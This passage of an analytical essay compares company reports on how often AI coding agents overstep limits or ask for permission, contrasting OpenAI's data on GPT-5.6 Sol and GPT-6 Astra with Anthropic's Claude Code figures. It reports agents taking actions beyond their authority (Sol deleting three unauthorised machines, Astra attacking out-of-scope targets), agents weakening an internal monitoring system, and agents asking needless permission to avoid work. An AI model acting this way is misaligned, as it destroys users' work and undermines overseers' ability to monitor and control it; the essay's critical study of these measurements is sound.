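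OpenAI reports that Sol took level 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5, and that monitoring of real internal use showed increases of similar size. The company stresses that the absolute rates remain low. In *The Agentic Blast Radius*, Vaughan cites the card for rates of 0.003% of simulated turns for GPT-5.5 and 0.019% for Sol, about a sixfold increase. He describes these as rates of destructive behaviour, but OpenAI's category is broader.

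The size of the increase is uncertain because the counts are so small. If OpenAI had rated 100,000 turns from each model, these rates would correspond to 3 cases and 19. Chance alone would then be unlikely to explain the whole difference, but the true increase could be anywhere from about twofold to about twentyfold. Vaughan also argues that a heavy user who triggers thousands of actions a day should expect a destructive event within a working week. But OpenAI rated turns, which can each contain many actions, so the rate can't be applied to each action.

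The comparison holds the task, the user and the earlier conversation constant, which isn't possible with live data. Its simulated tool results were fairly realistic. A model asked to pick the real session out of a pair chose the simulated one 42% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart.

A second difficulty is that the monitor's ratings depend partly on a model's written reasoning. In a separate test of destructive actions, OpenAI found that Sol described its planned deletions more explicitly than GPT-5.5 did, which made them easier to detect but not necessarily more common. Something similar could explain part of the rise in level 3 behaviour, but it is less likely to explain a sixfold difference. According to thezvi's *GPT-5.6*, the OpenAI researcher Micah Carroll called the misalignment in coding tasks concerning.

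OpenAI attributes the behaviour to the model's eagerness to finish and its assumption that it may do anything the user hasn't clearly prohibited. In one example, a user authorised Sol to delete three named machines. Sol couldn't find them, so it deleted three others without asking, which may have destroyed some unsaved work. The company suspects that Sol's greater persistence at the highest reasoning settings is part of the cause, and it found that the effects could be stronger when the instructions emphasised persistence.

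Sol was still reliable when a written policy told it to ask. In computer-use tests, it sought the required confirmation in 98% of cases involving financial transactions and 99% of those involving high-stakes messages, compared with 100% and 98% for GPT-5.5. Its difficulty therefore seems to be with limits it has to infer. OpenAI also treats needless requests for confirmation as a fault, and has built a test of whether a monitor can spot an agent that asks permission in order to avoid a task it could do. If the company also penalises such requests in training, it has to distinguish them from necessary ones, or it will discourage both.

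Later results on overstepping differ by type of work. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*, OpenAI found about half as many higher-severity cases for GPT-6 Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. In simulated cybersecurity work, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that Astra went beyond its authorised targets and completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. The rate fell substantially when the instructions stated that anything not listed was out of scope.

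On 20 October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened parts of an internal monitoring system during coding tasks, and said it did not yet have a "satisfying explanation" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*).

### How often Claude Code asks

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports data that look more favourable to restraint. In about 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions, the agent asked for clarification more often as tasks became more complex, and more often than people interrupted it. On the most complex tasks, it asked in 16.4% of turns and people interrupted in 7.1%, according to figures reproduced by the software company Cosmic. A turn here runs from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks something or is interrupted.

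Anthropic says that Claude Code asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and takes this as a sign that the agent has some sense of its own uncertainty. An agent without that sense could produce the same pattern. If it had a fixed 1% chance of asking a question at each step, it would ask in about 8% of turns that take 8 steps and 17% of turns that take 18 steps. Complex tasks usually take more steps, so the pattern isn't enough to distinguish good judgement from a constant habit. Anthropic also cautions that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that its Plan Mode feature may affect how often it asks.

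The company also had Claude sort the reasons for a sample of stops into groups.

| Most common reasons why Claude Code stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer the user a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

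Almost half of these stops were about what the user wanted, and about one in nine were to ask for permission. That fits the earlier argument that an agent can benefit more easily from asking what to build than from asking what it may destroy. But the small share of permission requests does not show that the agent is reluctant to ask. Claude Code's default settings already require the user to approve each action, so the agent often doesn't need to ask for permission in words.

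Interruptions depend on users as well as on the agent. People with about 10 sessions of experience interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. New users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with 750 sessions of experience. Experienced users seem to let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. In 32% of interruptions, the person supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in some of those cases the agent may have been wrong not to ask.

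The product's users also changed during the study. The 99.9th-percentile turn length grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic concludes that better models were not the only cause. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users doubled. If turn length can change this much because different people bring different work, a change in how often the agent asks may have little to do with its training.

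### Why the companies' figures do not settle the question

Anthropic's 16.4% and the 0.019% reported for GPT-5.6 Sol measure different things, so one agent could have both rates. Anthropic counted all questions, whether or not they were needed, while OpenAI counted only serious failures to hold back. A fair comparison would need to apply the same measure to both agents on the same tasks.

The figures also don't show what outcome rewards teach on their own. Anthropic says that it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, so Claude Code's questions aren't evidence that an agent keeps asking when only the final result is rewarded. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes similar training for GPT-5, which was taught to admit its limits or ask for clarification when tasks were impossibly large or under-specified. GPT-5.6's overstepping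 isn't clean evidence that an agent stops asking under outcome rewards either, because OpenAI does not disclose what share of its training rewarded completion or how that share changed between models.

All these reports also depend on what each company looked for. OpenAI found the long-task model's failures because it was monitoring limited internal use, and a developer that monitored less would have had fewer incidents to report. Cursor noticed that Composer asked too many questions because it tracked how often the agent edited code. That measure would not have revealed an agent that asked too few questions, because its editing rate would have stayed high.
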